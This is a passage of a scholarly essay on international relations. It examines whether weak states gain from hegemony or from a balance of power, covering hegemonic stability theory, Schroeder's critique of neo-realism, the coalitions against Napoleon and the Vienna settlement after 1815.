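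Gilpin did not expect any such order to last. He thought the cost of upholding it tends to grow faster than the hegemon's income. Weapons become more expensive, other states copy the hegemon's technology, its citizens come to prefer consumption to investment, and its allies let it pay for their defence. The free riding that makes hegemony attractive to the weak therefore helps end it. A declining hegemon can raise more revenue, give up commitments or attack its rising rival, and in Gilpin's reading of history the usual outcome was another hegemonic war. In *The Political Economy of International Relations*, Gilpin (1987) calls the years from 1914 to 1944 the interregnum between British and American leadership. Weak states went through both world wars and the Depression in that period. A fair account of hegemony has to include such intervals as well as the stable decades, particularly for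 small states that stopped arming because the hegemon protected them.

### When the hegemon sends the weak a bill

In the public good example, the large state pays because nobody else will. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, separated this benevolent version of the theory from a coercive one, in which the hegemon is strong enough to make others contribute. The coercive version is more plausible in one way, since a state much stronger than its neighbours can make them pay. But a hegemon that can collect a fair share can also collect more than the good is worth to those who pay. The numbers used above allow many arrangements, three of which follow.

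| What the small states pay the hegemon | Hegemon's net gain | Small states' net gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 − 30 = 10 | 60 | 70 |
| 30, the full cost | 40 − 30 + 30 = 40 | 60 − 30 = 30 | 70 |
| 70 | 40 − 30 + 70 = 80 | 60 − 70 = −10 | 70 |

In the last row, the small states would be better off with no order at all. The total is 70 in every row, so a researcher who measured only whether the world economy was stable could not tell the rows apart. Finding out whether weak states gain from hegemony also requires measuring what they give up for it.

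Weak states may give up freedom rather than money in return for protection, as they did when they accepted the Western conditions that Ghincea describes. He thinks those conditions brought immense benefits to people who had lived under repression, but that the economic conditions increased inequality.

Critics have also questioned whether free trade is a public good. A government can tax imports from one country and admit them from another, so it can exclude whomever it likes. A very large buyer may even profit from a tariff. If a hegemon buys most of a small country's coffee and taxes it, sales fall and the growers have to lower their price, so they bear part of the tax. In *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, Gowa reports that critics concluded that hegemony was unnecessary for an open world economy and might even work against it, but she thinks they overstate their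 case. A hegemon that taxes its suppliers this way gives them a reason to trade elsewhere, though the smallest may have no other buyers.

### Can a few states, or their institutions, replace a hegemon?

Snidal also argued that a small group of states can do what a hegemon does. In the example of five equal states, only two need to contribute. A hegemon's decline might even help, because the next-largest states can no longer assume that others will contribute. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agreed that cooperation can survive a hegemon's decline, but considered Snidal's argument for this ill-founded and built a different model to support the same conclusion.

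Kindleberger doubted that a group would act fast enough. A lender of last resort may have to move within hours, and the International Monetary Fund, the agency that lends to governments in trouble, takes much longer to decide. Since 1961, central banks had arranged to lend one another their currencies in an emergency. He considered this arrangement ideal, except that it reassured nobody when a leading bank held back. When Mexico ran out of dollars in August 1982, the Federal Reserve lent it money to tide it over while the Fund negotiated a more lasting arrangement.

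Weak states have to worry about more than how fast a group acts, because its members can also agree to harm them, as Poland's neighbours did. They may fare better if known rules bind the group. Keohane began to explain why states want such rules in *The demand for international regimes* (1982) and developed the argument in *After Hegemony* (1984). He argued that institutions let governments see what others are doing, make new bargains easier to strike, and damage the reputation of states that break their word. Building an institution takes considerable resources, and a hegemon may have to provide many of them. Maintaining one takes fewer, so the members have reason to keep it going after the hegemon has declined.

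If Keohane is right, weak states can keep many of the economic benefits of hegemony without a hegemon. But he was writing mainly about rich market economies with many common interests, and his argument is weaker where strong states want something the rules forbid. In 1973, Kindleberger had already described international institutions with real authority as the most attractive future, though perhaps the least likely.

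### Testing the economic claim

Krasner (1976), in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, compared the distribution of power with the openness of trade in six periods from 1820 onwards. The theory fitted three of them. Trade opened as Britain rose, became somewhat more restricted in the 1880s and 1890s as its lead shrank, and opened again under the United States from 1945 to 1960. The theory fitted the other three less well. Trade became more open between 1900 and 1913 although Britain was declining, closed between the wars although the United States was by then very strong, and stayed largely open after 1960 as the American lead narrowed. To explain these exceptions, Krasner argued that policies outlive the conditions that produced them, because firms and officials who have adapted to a policy defend it until a crisis discredits it.

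Even where open trade and monetary stability coincided with British dominance, Britain's role in producing them is doubtful. Timothy McKeown's *Hegemonic Stability Theory and 19th Century Tariff Levels in Europe* (1983) found that British governments made little effort to get other countries to lower their tariffs. Britain also sometimes needed other countries' help in a financial panic. When Barings, a great London bank, nearly failed in 1890, the Bank of England borrowed gold from France and Russia. Eichengreen's *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System* (1987) examined the system under Britain, under the United States and between the wars, and concluded that even the stable periods had depended heavily on cooperation among several countries.

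The 1970s and 1980s were a better test of the theory, because its founders had predicted that American decline would bring instability and closed markets. Webb and Krasner found that the American share of the combined output of the OECD, a group of rich market economies, fell from 58 per cent in 1953 to 40 per cent in 1970, and was still 40 per cent in 1986. World trade still kept growing faster than world output in every decade. Tariffs fell further, and international bank lending rose from $12 billion in 1964 to almost $1.5 trillion in 1985.

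In other respects, the world economy did less well. Quotas and similar barriers covered 20 per cent of the manufactured goods that OECD countries consumed in 1980 and 30 per cent in 1983. An embargo by Arab oil exporters failed in 1967, but another succeeded in 1973, after the United States had lost the spare oil production that could have made up the shortage. Debt greatly reduced living standards in some poor countries. Webb and Krasner still concluded that the world economy had performed too well for anyone to claim both that stability requires a hegemon and that the United States was no longer one.

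Defenders of the theory can reply that the United States was still a hegemon, since it was far larger relative to its competitors than Britain had ever been. But nobody had set in advance how large a lead a hegemon needs, so they risk calling a country a hegemon for as long as things go well. Others argue, as Krasner did, that a loss of power takes time to have effects. Webb and Krasner point out that nobody had worked out how long this should take, and without an estimate, almost any delay is compatible with the theory.

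A third defence is that Kindleberger's theory is about crises, and that the United States was still performing the functions he assigned to a hegemon in the early 1980s, by keeping its market open and lending to large debtors. It did so again in 2008, but selectively. That September, the Federal Reserve offered dollars to the central banks of Denmark, Norway and Sweden, but it made no such arrangement with Iceland, whose banks collapsed in October.

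Webb and Krasner explain American generosity mainly by the Cold War. The open economy was confined to the American side, and the United States let Western Europe and Japan depart from free trade to keep them on that side. If they are right, hegemonic stability theory's best example of a generous hegemon was generous partly because it had a rival, so it does not show how a hegemon without one would treat weak states.

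## Do states in fact balance against the strongest?

The Cold War balance may have helped America's allies, but weak states can rely on a balance only if one forms in time. Waltz expected balances to form repeatedly, and scholars have traditionally agreed that states resist a growing power. Statesmen have more often assumed that states side with it. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, quotes the American diplomat Dean Acheson's 1947 warning to the cabinet that if Greece fell into the Russian orbit, the effects would reach Turkey, Italy, France and the rest of Western Europe. In 1635 Spain's chief minister, Olivares, feared that if his king lost Milan, Flanders or Germany, the other possessions would follow. If these men were right, success attracts followers, and a weak state that resists a rising power may find that its neighbours have already joined the stronger side.

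### Schroeder's survey of European diplomacy

In *Historical Reality vs. Neo-realist Theory* (1994), Schroeder tested neo-realism, the school of thought that follows Waltz, against European politics from 1648 to 1945. He took neo-realists to claim that states under anarchy have to rely on self-help, which he understood as using their own power and that of others to deter or compel opponents, and that they therefore balance against any state that threatens to dominate. On his reading, neo-realists also claim that all states perform much the same functions, though some are better equipped for them than others, and that the same patterns recur from century to century because anarchy persists.

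Schroeder found that in each major period most states tried, if they could, to protect their vital interests by means other than balancing. Many practised what he called hiding, which meant ignoring the threat, declaring neutrality, withdrawing into isolation, or seeking a great power's protection without promising to fight for it. Others tried transcending, which meant removing the source of the conflict through shared rules or institutions. Many bandwagoned, accepting some loss of independence in return for protection or a share of the gains. He thought small states bandwagoned more often than they balanced, and that balancing was often a fallback after other efforts had failed.

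German states responded to a crisis in 1785 in different ways. The Holy Roman Empire was then a loose union of several hundred German territories, and its emperor, Joseph II of Austria, wanted to trade the Austrian Netherlands for Bavaria. Some princes joined a Prussian-led league against him, while others tried to stay out. Some of the smallest states appealed to the law of the Empire and tried to form their own union, because they could not stop Austria or Prussia by force. Joseph gave up the exchange, but the Empire ended twenty-one years later, and by then most of its smallest members had lost their independence.

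Large coalitions fought Louis XIV of France from 1688 to 1697 and again from 1701, which looks like better evidence for balancing. But Schroeder argued that England entered the first war because of domestic politics and fought the second for colonies and trade. Between the wars, England's king, William III, had agreed with Louis to divide the Spanish inheritance. After Peter the Great of Russia defeated the Swedish army in 1709, smaller powers joined him mainly to get a share of Sweden's empire. In the 1930s Germany's neighbours tried neutrality, appeasement and alignment with Hitler, and some of those that had joined him changed sides when the war turned against him.

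England's motives made little practical difference to the Dutch, because a coalition that fights for colonies can stop a conqueror as well as one that fights for the balance of power. The scramble for Swedish territory is more worrying for weak parties, because there states joined the winner's side in the hope of gain.

### The coalitions against Napoleon

The wars against revolutionary and Napoleonic France are the most important case, because France came closer to dominating Europe than any state had for centuries. Coalitions fought it from 1792 and finally defeated it in 1814 and 1815. The usual account is that states joined these coalitions to balance against French power.

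Schroeder argued that most states stopped resisting revolutionary France once its real strength became apparent. Prussia, Austria, Russia and Spain were each its ally for a considerable time. In his view, wars kept breaking out mainly because Napoleon attacked or humiliated states that were trying to avoid him or work with him. Rosecrance and Lo (1996), in *Balancing, Stability, and War*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing Napoleon with the Soviet Union. They judged the French threat at least as great, yet states balanced against the Soviet Union from 1945 and did not balance against Napoleon until 1813. They attributed the difference to France's combination of threats, which its victories made believable, with rewards for states that stayed out of the coalitions. They denied that the usual contrast between bipolar and multipolar systems could explain it.

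Whiteneck (2001), in *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing*, replied that these states had been beaten and so had not chosen a side. He listed ten occasions on which a state left a British-led coalition. Eight were due to defeat, invasion, occupation or the threat of invasion, and the other two to a Prussian quarrel over Polish territory and Tsar Paul of Russia's hostility towards Britain. Most of these states also came back. Between 1792 and 1815 Britain spent twenty-two years at war with France, Russia thirteen and a half, Austria thirteen, Spain and Portugal ten each, and Prussia eight.

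Whiteneck argues that they returned because Britain led and paid. Britain gave its allies £9.5 million in subsidies from 1793 to 1802 and £23.25 million from 1803 to 1812, and from 1808 a British army fought in Spain and Portugal. To show how this could change a government's decision, he ranked the possible outcomes for a continental power such as Austria from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| Austria's situation and choice | If France offers a reward | If France threatens punishment |
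|---|---|---|
| Without active British help: stay out | 3 | 2 |
| Without active British help: join the coalition | 4 | 1 |
| With active British help: stay out | 3 | 1 |
| With active British help: join the coalition | 2 | 4 |

Whiteneck also assumed that France does better by threatening than by rewarding, whatever Austria does. Austria can therefore expect a threat, so only the last column affects its decision. It stays out without British help, because 2 is better than 1, and joins with British help, because 4 is better than 1. The game shows that Whiteneck's explanation is coherent but not that it is correct, since he chose the rankings himself. British money failed to save Austria in 1805, when Napoleon took Vienna and then beat the Austrians and Russians at Austerlitz.

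Whiteneck is persuasive about Austria, which fought repeatedly and gave up only after heavy defeats, but much less so about Prussia. He dates Prussia's first exit to 1793, after losses in the Rhineland, but it made peace in 1795, when its government was also busy with the third partition of Poland. It then stayed neutral for eleven years, which is plainly hiding. In 1803 it received German land worth far more than it had lost to France, and after Austerlitz it accepted Hanover from Napoleon. It went to war with him only later in 1806, and he crushed it within weeks.

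Russia allied with France in 1807 just after Napoleon beat its army at Friedland, which supports Whiteneck's account. But as Schweller points out, Napoleon also offered Tsar Alexander a frontier on the Vistula, control of Finland and a free hand against the Ottomans in Europe. When Austria fought France again in 1809, Alexander gave the Austrians no effective help. Schweller concludes that the final coalition against Napoleon would never have formed if he had not kept attacking his own allies and neutral states. By February 1814 the coalition's forces were twice the size of his.

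Small states could not wait that long. The republic of Venice stayed neutral when France and Austria fought in northern Italy in 1796. The following year Bonaparte overthrew its government and, as part of a peace settlement, gave the city and much of its territory to Austria, one of the main powers in the coalition. Venice never regained its independence. Denmark was also neutral in 1807, when Britain bombarded Copenhagen and took the Danish fleet because it feared that France would seize it. Denmark then allied with France. Whether or not the great powers were balancing in these years, neither state could rely on them for protection.

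### The theorists' replies

The year after Schroeder's article appeared, the political scientists Colin Elman and Miriam Fendius Elman accused him of mistaking one neo-realist theory for the whole school. Their letter and his reply make up *History vs. Neo-realism* (Elman, Elman and Schroeder 1995). The Elmans argued that neo-realists share the assumptions that states live under anarchy, look after themselves and respond mainly to outside dangers, but draw different predictions from these assumptions. They counted Gilpin as a neo-realist, and he expects long periods of hegemony because weaker states can see that a challenge would fail. Gilpin would therefore have expected what Schroeder observed, that most states in the seventeenth century did not take on France because they could not fight a great power on equal terms.

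The Elmans also objected that Schroeder had equated self-help with balancing. A state that hides or bandwagons to survive is still looking after itself. The opposite of self-help would be what they called other-help, in which a state cares about another's security as it does about its own, and Schroeder had given no examples of it.

Waltz's defenders pointed out that he expects balancing to fail at times. In a multipolar system, a state may leave the fighting to others, which theorists call buck-passing, or an ally may drag it into an unnecessary war. Domestic politics may also keep a government from responding to a threat. The slow response to Germany before each world war therefore does not refute him.

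Despite these objections, the Elmans accepted Schroeder's main finding. They agreed that, on his evidence, balancing was the exception and balances usually failed to form, and that this contradicted one of Waltz's predictions. They wanted to keep the theory until somebody had a better one, and to amend it or work out where it applies. A government might join a stronger foreign power, for example, because its most dangerous enemies were at home.

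Schroeder answered that this defence made neo-realism impossible to disprove and therefore useless to historians. Borrowing a phrase from the physicist Wolfgang Pauli, he called the theory "not even wrong". If balancing, hiding, bandwagoning and transcending all count as self-help, nothing a state did could count as evidence against neo-realism. He thought "other-help" was an empty category, because a state that valued others' survival as much as its own would no longer be a state.

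Vasquez (1997), in *The Realist Paradigm and Degenerative versus Progressive Research Programs*, made this complaint formal by applying a standard from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. Lakatos held that scholars may repair a theory after an awkward result, but that the repair counts as progress only if it predicts something new that proves true. Vasquez argued that realists had been adding exceptions and new terms without meeting this standard. If one realist theory predicts balancing and another predicts bandwagoning, realists can count either outcome as support for their school.

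Waltz replied in the same issue of the journal with *Evaluating Theories* (1997). He held that a theory is a simplified picture of the forces at work in one domain, and that scholars should judge it more by how well it explains than by how well it predicts. States try various strategies to survive, including bandwagoning, which can look easier and more rewarding than balancing. Because his theory concerns long-run tendencies, a list of states that bandwagoned does not refute it.

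This is a reasonable account of what theories are for, but it removes much of the reason for the weak to prefer a balance of power. Schroeder's evidence most undermines the belief that a small state can count on help. The Elmans accepted that evidence, and Waltz never promised that help would come.

### Why counting cases cannot settle it

In a 2010 chapter on the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, Schroeder conceded that counting cases could not settle whether states balance against the strongest, but he did not withdraw his view of the period. A reviewer in Times Higher Education thought the chapter showed that neo-realism was a poor guide even to an age of constant war, because governments also kept trying to agree on ground rules.

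Counting the states that balance does not show whether a balance forms, because that depends on their combined strength. Suppose that the strongest state has 40 per cent of the strength in a system, three other great powers have 15 per cent each, and fifteen small states have 1 per cent each. If the three great powers combine and the small states hide, the coalition outweighs the strongest state by 45 to 40, although only three of the other eighteen states are balancing. If instead the small states combine and the great powers hide, fifteen of the eighteen are balancing, but the strongest state still outweighs them by 40 to 15. Balances could therefore form, as Waltz claims, even if most states seldom balance, as Schroeder claims.

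The same state can also be evidence for either answer. Austria fought France in five wars, but its emperor married his daughter to Napoleon in 1810, and an Austrian corps took part in the invasion of Russia in 1812. A historian who codes Austria once a year will get a different total from one who codes it once a war. Both totals omit successful deterrence, because a ruler who doesn't attack for fear of a coalition leaves no crisis to count.

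The historian Marc Trachtenberg has pointed out that Schroeder used balance-of-power reasoning in his earlier work. Nenashi (2016), in *Paul W. Schroeder's International History*, dates the change to the early 1970s, when Schroeder came to see the eighteenth-century balance as a fearful cycle of competition that victimized weaker and smaller states. This change of mind does not refute his 1994 article, but it does suggest that a careful scholar can read much the same diplomacy as evidence for or against balancing.

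### Systems outside modern Europe

Most of the evidence on both sides of this dispute comes from modern Europe, which may be an unusual case. Rome conquered much of Europe, but no state since has conquered all of it. Stuart Kaufman, Richard Little and William Wohlforth therefore brought together specialists on other parts of the world for *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007). In an article that year, they and several colleagues reported eight case studies spanning more than two thousand years, including the ancient Near East, the Mediterranean in the age of Rome, and early India and China.

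"Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History" found no general tendency towards balance. Some systems stayed balanced for long periods, while others fell under a single power. The difference depended largely on factors that balance-of-power theorists had neglected, such as whether a conqueror could govern the territory it took and whether new powers could enter the system from outside. Coalitions often failed because each member hoped the others would carry the burden, the same free riding that Olson and Zeckhauser found inside NATO.

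China before its unification is the clearest example. By the fourth century BC seven large states were competing there, and Qin, the westernmost, several times faced a coalition of the others. Qin broke up these coalitions by offering separate terms to individual members. It conquered Han, the weakest of the seven, in 230 BC and then took the rest within nine years. Qi, on the east coast, had stayed at peace with Qin and refused to help the others. It surrendered last, in 221 BC.

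In the centuries before that conquest, the large states held one another in check while absorbing more than a hundred smaller ones. Few small states survived to benefit from the balance, though its defenders can fairly say that it kept China divided for a very long time.

Eight cases are too few to estimate how often balances fail, and the records for some are thin. But a law of politics should hold outside the region where scholars first proposed it, and balancing did not reliably do so.

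### What weak states tend to do

Studies of whether weak states balance or bandwagon often examined different kinds of state, which may explain why they seem to disagree. Stephen Walt, in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), found that balancing was far more common than bandwagoning in the Middle East. He argued that states balance against threats, which depend on a power's total strength, nearness, weapons and intentions. But he expected weak states to bandwagon more readily when the threatening power was close and no ally was available. Eric Labs, who studied small states, concluded in 1992 that bandwagoning was their last choice.

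Schweller objected to how Walt and Labs had selected their cases. Walt looked only at states that faced a serious threat, and he defined bandwagoning as giving in to it. Labs left out small states that joined the stronger side for a share of the spoils. Both therefore left out unthreatened states that saw a chance to gain. Schweller thought such states were common, because bandwagoning rarely requires the sacrifices that balancing always does.

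He sorted states by how much they would sacrifice to keep what they have and how much they would sacrifice to get more. Weak states fall into two of his groups. "Lambs" will sacrifice little for either, often because their governments are fragile or their societies divided, and they tend to appease a threatening power or keep out of its way. "Jackals" will sacrifice much to defend what they have and even more to gain territory, so they follow a stronger aggressor and take what it leaves.

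Hungary was a jackal in this sense. It received part of Slovakia after the Munich agreement of 1938 and more Czechoslovak territory in March 1939, and in return it brought its foreign policy into line with Germany's. Bavaria, Baden, Württemberg and Hesse-Darmstadt did much the same in 1806 when they joined Napoleon's Confederation of the Rhine, and he enlarged them at the expense of the tiny German states around them. In both cases, fairly weak states gained because weaker ones lost land or disappeared. Researchers who look only at whether "small states" gained from siding with the strong will miss these losses.

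Schweller's groups are easier to apply in hindsight than in advance, since he gives no independent way to measure how much a government would sacrifice. He classes Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia in the 1930s as lambs that bandwagoned with Hitler. But Czechoslovakia mobilised its army in 1938 and gave way only after Britain and France had agreed to its partition. Yugoslavia signed a pact with Germany in March 1941, and two days later its officers overthrew the government.

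A weak state can have sensible reasons to avoid confronting an aggressor. The aggressor may exhaust itself or be content with what it has already taken. Its allies may quarrel over the spoils, or its own people may tire of war. Its growth may also alarm a stronger state into fighting it. Winston Churchill criticized Europe's neutral states for reasoning this way, saying that each hopes that "if he feeds the crocodile enough, the crocodile will eat him last". When every small state waits, the aggressor can deal with them one at a time. In 1940 Germany invaded five neutral states: Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Sweden and Switzerland, also neutral, escaped invasion, partly because Germany could get much of what it wanted from them by trade.

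The cases suggest that most weak states hide for as long as they can. When hiding fails, they usually submit to a threatening power that is near and has no strong opponent at hand, and a few join it willingly for gain. They are most likely to balance when a much stronger ally has already committed and will bear most of the cost, as Britain did in the later wars against Napoleon. Finland, for example, had a long Soviet border and no promise of Western help, and it stayed outside both alliances throughout the Cold War. It applied to join NATO in 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when the United States and its allies were willing to admit it.

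## Did small states owe their security after 1815 to balance or to hegemony?

Schroeder (1986), in *The 19th-Century International System*, claimed that between 1815 and 1848, small European states had less reason to fear conquest or annexation by a great power than at any time before or since. Historians had usually credited the peace of those years to a restored balance of power, but Schroeder came to describe the period as one of hegemony.

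The Vienna settlement was the set of treaties that fixed Europe's borders in 1814 and 1815. Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia had beaten France, but they drew borders that France could also accept, and soon admitted it to their meetings. They linked the treaties, so almost every government held something under them that it did not want to risk.

Europe became much more peaceful after 1815. Schroeder cites estimates of 1,858,000 battlefield deaths in European wars from 1715 to 1792 and 635,000 from 1815 to 1914. Allowing for the longer period and a population that had nearly doubled, the yearly death rate fell to between a seventh and an eighth of its earlier level. He warns that such figures are unreliable, but the gap is too wide for counting errors to explain. The figures also leave out the wars of 1792 to 1815 and the First World War.

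### Two powers stronger than the rest

Schroeder argues in *International politics, peace, and war, 1815-1914* that balancing could not have worked in the most important crises, because Britain and Russia were so much stronger than Austria, Prussia and France, and so much harder to attack. Between 1805 and 1815, foreign armies entered Vienna, Berlin and Paris. Napoleon also reached Moscow, but the retreat destroyed his army, and he never crossed the Channel. Austria, Prussia and France could hope to resist Russia with Britain's help, or Britain with Russia's. When Britain and Russia agreed, the other three had no great power left to turn to.

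Schroeder called the order after 1815 a dual hegemony, British in the west and Russian in the east. He thought the other powers tolerated it because Britain and Russia seldom used their superiority and left them smaller spheres of their own, such as Austria's in Italy.

British supremacy at sea also became easier for other states to tolerate. At Vienna, Britain refused even to discuss maritime law, and the other governments gave way. But over the following decades the British navy cleared pirates from the Red Sea and the Persian Gulf and guarded sea lanes that everyone used, and Britain opened its colonies to foreign trade. For most of the century it did not seriously interfere when France and the Netherlands enlarged their own empires. Much of this resembles the public goods Kindleberger expected from a leading power, though the peoples these empires conquered suffered greatly as a result.

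Schroeder's own earlier work casts doubt on the word "hegemony". In 1986 he wrote that no state dominated nineteenth-century Europe, that Russia never controlled even the centre of the continent, and that Britain had little weight on land. As Lord Salisbury, a later British prime minister, put it, "We are fish". His two accounts are compatible if Britain and Russia could settle a question together but neither could dictate to Europe alone. Each could then check the other, and Europe was closer to a balance between two very strong powers than to hegemony.

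Latent hegemony is also hard to detect. If Russia leaves a weak neighbour alone, it may be a hegemon that does not want to act or a power that is afraid to act.

### How intermediary bodies worked

Dual hegemony does not by itself explain why strong states left small ones in existence. Schroeder explained this through what he called intermediary bodies, smaller states or confederations that separated the great powers and gave them something to manage together. An ordinary buffer state keeps two armies apart, but each neighbour may be tempted to seize it before the other does. In an intermediary body, several powers had recognised interests and none had an exclusive say. Any power that seized it would have injured all the others, and each could keep some influence there without fighting.

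Many states had an interest in the small Kingdom of the United Netherlands, which joined the Dutch provinces to Belgium and Luxembourg. The victors created it as a barrier against France. Prussia regarded it as a sphere of influence to share with Britain, and the Austrian foreign minister, Metternich, saw it as a link between Britain and Austria. Its king was also Grand Duke of Luxembourg and so a German prince, and the lesser German rulers counted on him as an ally against Austria and Prussia. Russia married a grand duchess to his heir.

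The Belgians revolted against Dutch rule in 1830, which could easily have started a general war. The five great powers met in London and agreed to make Belgium an independent and neutral state under their joint guarantee. Most of the obstacles came from the Dutch and the Belgians. In August 1831 a Dutch army invaded, a French army drove it out, and the French then withdrew because Britain insisted. The Dutch king refused to sign a final treaty until 1839. Belgium, which had been a battlefield for centuries, then had peace until 1914.

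In Switzerland, the great powers put together a confederation that the quarrelling cantons could not have formed alone. They declared it neutral and guaranteed its constitution. A neutral Switzerland kept the Alpine passes out of the hands of any one power and gave all its neighbours a safe area of influence. The guarantee also gave each of them grounds to interfere if the Swiss failed to meet their obligations.

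Scandinavia needed fewer formal arrangements for its security. Russia, Prussia and Britain all wanted free passage between the Baltic and the North Sea, and none tried to control the region exclusively. After Sweden took Norway from Denmark in 1814, the great powers no longer fought over the north as they had throughout the eighteenth century. The Norwegians declared independence that spring but had to give it up after a short war with Sweden.

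The German Confederation was the largest and most important intermediary body. Austria and Prussia had fought each other repeatedly in the eighteenth century, and their wars had ruined much of Germany and let in the French and the Russians. Prussia now wanted to divide Germany into two spheres, but the peacemakers joined about forty states in a defensive league that Austria and Prussia had to lead together. Neither could absorb a small member without breaking with the other, and the arrangement kept their rivalry manageable for almost half a century. But it protected only the states that had lasted until 1815, and nobody restored the many small ones that had disappeared under Napoleon.

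According to Schroeder, the statesmen of 1815 had not planned most of what they achieved and made many of the arrangements for other reasons. He thought they respected small states because they had learned that they needed buffers on every side and that their own independence was tied to that of lesser states, not out of kindness. This is very close to Taylor's point about the mutual jealousy of the great powers. The difference from eighteenth-century Poland is that the powers had agreed in advance to decide matters jointly, so one power's gain did not have to lead its rivals to demand equal shares of territory.

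### How grouping restrained a strong power

In Schroeder's account, when a great power threatened the settlement, the others usually responded with what he called "grouping". They drew it into joint consultation and pressed it as a group to keep to the treaties, rather than assembling an army against it. A government that went ahead alone would lose its standing among the powers and its say in their next decisions.

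Russia's response to the Greek revolt is probably the best example. In 1821 the Greeks rose against the Ottoman Empire, whose authorities massacred Greeks and interfered with Russian shipping. Tsar Alexander I sent an ultimatum and prepared for war. Metternich and the British foreign secretary, Castlereagh, had no army ready to stop him, so they appealed to his fear of revolution and his attachment to the alliance. Alexander held back. According to an internal Russian report from 1826, cited by Rendall (2006) in *Defensive realism and the Concert of Europe*, he had not wanted to damage his relations with the leading powers, weaken the guarantees of peace or help revolutionaries, and he had hoped the allies would cooperate with him. Rendall finds some evidence that Alexander also feared a European coalition, but considers his commitment to the alliance at least as important.

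France's retreat in 1840 is more ambiguous. Mehemet Ali, the ruler of Egypt and a French client, had taken Syria from his overlord, the Ottoman sultan. The other four great powers ordered him to leave northern Syria without waiting for France to agree. Much of the French public demanded war, and the government began to arm. Schroeder regards the affair as a dispute over who would lead the Concert, in which the four held together and Austria and Prussia then helped France to back down with honour. But King Louis-Philippe said that France was not prepared for "a struggle of one against four", which suggests that the coalition had deterred him. Because the four powers could also have won a war, their pressure is very hard to distinguish from balancing.

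Grouping takes little effort, since nobody has to mobilise, but it works only on a government that wants to keep its place in the group. It also protects a small state only when the great powers disagree with whoever is threatening it. If they agree that a small state is the problem, they can use the same conferences against it.

### What the small states paid

The Concert's conferences authorised several such interventions. In 1820 a revolt in Naples forced King Ferdinand to accept a constitution. The eastern powers invited him to a conference at Laibach, now Ljubljana, where he renounced the constitution and asked for help. An Austrian army restored his full authority in 1821, and Austrian troops helped to put down a rising in Piedmont that year. In 1823 a French army restored the king's full authority in Spain. Switzerland's neighbours interfered in its affairs repeatedly until 1848, "sometimes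 illegitimately, sometimes with good reason", in Schroeder's judgement.

The king of Naples, who headed a weak state, wanted the Austrians to come. So did many other Italian rulers, who were even more afraid of revolution than Metternich was. The settlement protected these governments from their neighbours and also from their subjects, who had good reason to judge it differently.

The Poles did worst. At Vienna, the three powers that had partitioned Poland divided it again, this time giving Russia land deep in central Europe. Castlereagh argued in principle for an independent Poland, but few people thought it possible, and a restored Poland would probably have been a Russian dependency. The three powers promised their Polish subjects separate institutions and respect for their nationality. These promises helped Polish national life survive, but they were inadequate from the start, and the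 powers kept them less and less. Russia crushed a Polish revolt in 1831, and no foreign government intervened.

The treaties left the Free City of Cracow, a small piece of Poland, to govern itself under the protection of Russia, Prussia and Austria. After another Polish rising in 1846, the three protectors agreed that Austria should annex the city. Britain and France protested but did nothing more. Cracow was tiny, but its annexation is an exception to Schroeder's claim about the confidence of small states, and it falls within the period he chose.

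Other places changed hands in the peace settlement itself. According to the History News Network essay, the peacemakers exchanged territories as compensation without much regard for who lived in them. Prussia demanded all of Saxony and got about half.

Small states had some power after 1815, but it was mostly the power to obstruct, and the great powers set the agenda. Bavaria and Württemberg resisted the great powers over the German constitution from 1814 to 1816, and the Dutch and Belgians held up a settlement for eight years. Hedley Bull described the great powers' attitude as a "custodial duty" over the rest of Europe (Security History Network, 2019), which implies both protecting small states and making the important decisions for them. Small states fared very well in survival and exposure to war, but much less well in freedom and influence over the rules.

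### Balance, management or self-restraint

Edward Gulick's *Europe's Classical Balance of Power* (1955) sets out the older view that the peacemakers consciously restored a balance and that it worked. His case is strongest for the winter of 1814–15, when Tsar Alexander wanted Poland and Prussia wanted Saxony. On 3 January 1815 Austria, Britain and France signed a defensive alliance, and Bavaria and Hesse-Darmstadt soon joined it. Prussia then settled for part of Saxony. On Gulick's reading, Saxony survived, though weak, because a coalition had made the two most ambitious powers back down.

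Schroeder objected that Russia had won its dispute over Poland, and that Prussia gave way because it could not fight without Russia. Rendall adds that Alexander had begun to compromise before the alliance existed. One of the tsar's foreign ministers had written that Russia had Prussia and 500,000 men on its side, so Austria could only make friendly protests. Saxony therefore seems to have owed its survival at least as much to Russian indifference as to the alliance.

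Schroeder argued in a 1992 article that the Vienna settlement had not rested on a balance of power, and the *American Historical Review* printed several replies. Gruner (1992), in *Was There a Reformed Balance of Power System*, held that the settlement was a reformed balance, with built-in checks and many members of different size and strength. He denied that anyone had designed it as a hegemony of the great powers. That is probably true, but it does not refute Schroeder, who thought the system's most important features were unintended. Gruner's reading does fit the German Confederation well, since its small members helped keep Austria and Prussia in check.

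The political scientist Robert Jervis, who also took part in the exchange, attributed the stability to deliberate management by the great powers. He had explained earlier why such management is rare. In a balance of power, governments will ally with anyone and regard war as a normal instrument. A long war against a would-be hegemon weakens both habits, because the victors still distrust the loser and are tired of fighting. *From Balance to Concert* identifies only three concerts in modern history, each after such a war, and those that followed the two world wars broke down almost at once. On this account, small states after 1815 benefited from postwar attitudes that were bound to fade.

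Schroeder replied that earlier wars had also left Europe exhausted, and that some statesmen had badly wanted a lasting peace after each of them but had achieved nothing comparable. The settlement also lasted after the war-weariness had faded. Revolutions swept Europe from 1848 to 1850, and wars broke out in northern Italy and on the Danish border, but no two great powers fought each other and no international boundary had moved by the end.

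Rendall calls his position defensive realism, the view that states mainly seek security and that bids for domination usually fail because others combine against them. He thinks the balance of power continued to operate after 1815, above all against France. He quotes Branislav Slantchev's observation that for every piece of territory worth contesting, some coalition had a clear interest in blocking an undesirable change. But Rendall finds that the great powers were easy to deter, because most of their rulers were cautious and content with what they had. Tsar Nicholas I, for example, asked one of his generals in 1833, "What would I gain from the conquest of Turkey?"

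### Which observations would tell these readings apart?

If fear of a coalition protected weak states, strong powers should have stopped only when they expected effective resistance; self-restraint should sometimes have stopped them even when they expected none. Rendall's archival research makes this comparison possible because he reports what officials told one another in private.

| Crisis | Power that held back | Resistance it expected |
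|---|---|---|
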